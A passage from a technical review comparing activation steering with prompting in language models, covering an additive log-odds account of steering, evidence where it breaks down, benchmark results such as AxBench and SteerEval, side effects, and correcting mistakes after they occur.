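With $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the model needs 16 examples without steering. Steering worth 2 points reduces this to 4, and steering worth −2 points increases it to 36.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model whether it would make certain statements, after showing it up to 128 example questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist. They fitted the four constants separately for each persona. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the predicted flipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. The formula also worked well for Qwen-2.5-7B,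 Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B.

The first correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the left-out strengths lay between strengths used for fitting, and with many examples the probabilities stayed close to 1 anyway. The second correlation is better evidence because the flipping point is harder to predict.

Neither result shows that steering changes a prior belief, because $b$ and $a\,m$ appear only as a sum. The formula would fit equally well if steering added a fixed amount of evidence or favoured certain words. In the equation for the lead, a vector's direct effect on the scores is also the same in every context, so we should expect the sum to hold whenever later layers respond to the vector the same way for every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a similar rule for their simplified model, in which steering multiplies each token's probability by a fixed factor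 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

One of Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments looks much like the worked example. They tested whether Gemma-2-2B followed instructions about the format of its answer. With neither an instruction nor steering, 10.6% of answers had the right format, and adding a constant vector at one layer raised this only to 10.7%. The instruction alone raised it to 66.8%, and adding the vector as well raised it to 74.2%. The additive account can explain this if most answers were too far from flipping for the vector to matter until the instruction brought them closer.

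### Where the sum breaks down

Bigelow and colleagues found that with very strong steering, the probability drifted back towards 50%, even with long contexts, whereas the formula predicts near certainty. The strength at which this happened varied by persona. The finding fits the proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that a strong enough vector outweighs the prompt.

Absorption causes the opposite problem. If later layers remove small changes, as Jacopin reported for factual recall, the log-odds would stay flat at low steering strengths and then rise steeply, instead of following a straight line. Bigelow and colleagues found a roughly straight line at small strengths, but they had chosen the layer where steering worked best. Steering at most other layers had no clear effect on behaviour, and in another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at all. Their results therefore don't rule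 out thresholds at other layers or for other kinds of answers.

There is also evidence that steering does not change a model's beliefs. Shih and colleagues kept a task the same but changed which output labels stood for which results. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. If steering had changed what the model believed about the task, the model should have expressed the new belief with the new labels. The vectors seem to have favoured particular outputs instead. That explanation fits the persona experiments less well. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only favoured "yes" would not have helped on average.

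Billa could steer some concepts only at late layers, but found that a nonlinear probe could read them even at layers where steering had no effect. One could set $a$ to zero at those layers, but the formula doesn't explain why the model's representation of the concept can't be shifted there.

The restarts in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* do not fit the account easily either. Under it, a constant push off topic should keep the model off topic, and the off-topic text it writes should add evidence in the same direction. But Llama-3.3-70B occasionally went back to the question in response to that text. To cover such cases, the account would need a term for how the model evaluates its own text, which counting examples does not provide.

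### Prompting and steering on the same benchmark

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the first large comparison of the two methods. They gave Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B ordinary instructions and tried to make each answer include one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. A judging model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the original instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that scored zero on any of them scored zero overall.

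Prompting averaged 0.894 across two layers in each of the two models. The best steering method, which trained a vector for each concept, averaged 0.543. Steering with a vector computed from average activations scored 0.239, and steering with a sparse feature scored 0.165.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, they argue that the benchmark treated sparse features unfairly. With better methods of selecting and labelling features, they scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that averaged 0.615 in the original study, but still well below prompting.

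Heyman and Vandeputte beat prompting with A-PSR, a method that steers every layer and learns to set the steering strength for each token from that token's activations. It is trained to imitate the changes a successful prompt produces. The table compares A-PSR with prompting on AxBench and includes results from SteerEval, a benchmark from *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that rates answers from 0 to 4. The trained method on SteerEval is RePS, which learns a vector from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

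| Benchmark and model | Prompting | Vector from averages | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| SteerEval, Gemma-2-9B, broad aims | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| SteerEval, Gemma-2-9B, exact wording | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

In SteerEval, a broad aim might be to express autonomy, and the matching test of exact wording requires the word "self-authored". Steering did as well as prompting on the broad aims, but the vector computed from averages almost never produced the required words. This matters for correcting factual mistakes, which usually need one particular answer. A user can write "Tallahassee", while a vector for capital cities in general leaves the model to find the right one.

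*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar contrast. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. When the model had to imitate public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The paper suggests that steering can strengthen tendencies the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge that isn't active in the context.

A-PSR's lead over prompting also shrinks when side effects are counted. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using eleven measures of side effects that included knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals. Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. In Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it also lowered relevance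 by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

That result hardly depends on how much weight each side effect gets. Prompting kept its rank under more than 99% of random weightings, and under about 90% when most of the weight fell on a few measures. Prompting also transferred better to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Across these languages, it kept all of its overall gain in Gemma-2-2B, while A-PSR kept 92% and the vector from averages kept 46%.

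Prompting does not always work better than steering, however. Zhu and Zhu compared the two on Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models. Prompting worked well when they asked for the final answer to a maths problem in a box, but steering worked better when they asked for plain text. They suspect that the models tend to box their answers, and that the plain-text instruction has to overcome this tendency. Steering also gave stronger control on a test of refusing harmful requests. It may therefore be most useful when the model interprets an instruction correctly but has a strong tendency to do something else.

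### Before and after a mistake

All these benchmarks test whether a method can send a model in a chosen direction from the start. The instruction comes before the answer, and steering begins no later than the answer's first word. The persona experiments also measured a single answer, after examples that all pointed the same way. None of these tests required the model to correct a mistake it had already made.

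The evidence about redirecting a model after it has gone wrong comes from the feedback studies, the restart experiments and the test by Zur and colleagues, in which steering almost stopped working once the model had written "loss". None of these compared feedback and steering on the same mistake, so prompting's advantage over steering on AxBench may not carry over to corrections.

The written mistake can count as evidence against the right answer. If it takes 3 points from the right answer in the worked example, the model starts at −7 instead of −4. Feedback and steering each add as much as before, but together they now bring it only to −2, or 12%. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, accuracy levelled off after a few rounds of feedback, although the formula implies that evidence keeps growing with each example and that enough feedback should eventually overturn any answer. This might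 be partly because each failed round left another wrong answer in the prompt, which could cancel some of the new feedback.

A correction may also be less effective after a mistake than before it. Tsui's models corrected the same error far more often in a user's message than in their own reply, so the effect of evidence depends on whose text contains it. When steering failed after "loss", the right answer may have fallen too far behind the wrong one, or the vector may have had less effect at that point in the text. A stronger vector would be reasonable in the first case, while steering at another layer or restarting from an earlier token might be better in the second.

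An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by making the comparison that Jacopin's test lacked. They would let a model write a wrong answer, vary the feedback and the steering strength as Bigelow and colleagues did, and check whether each unit of steering adds as much to the log-odds as it did before the mistake.
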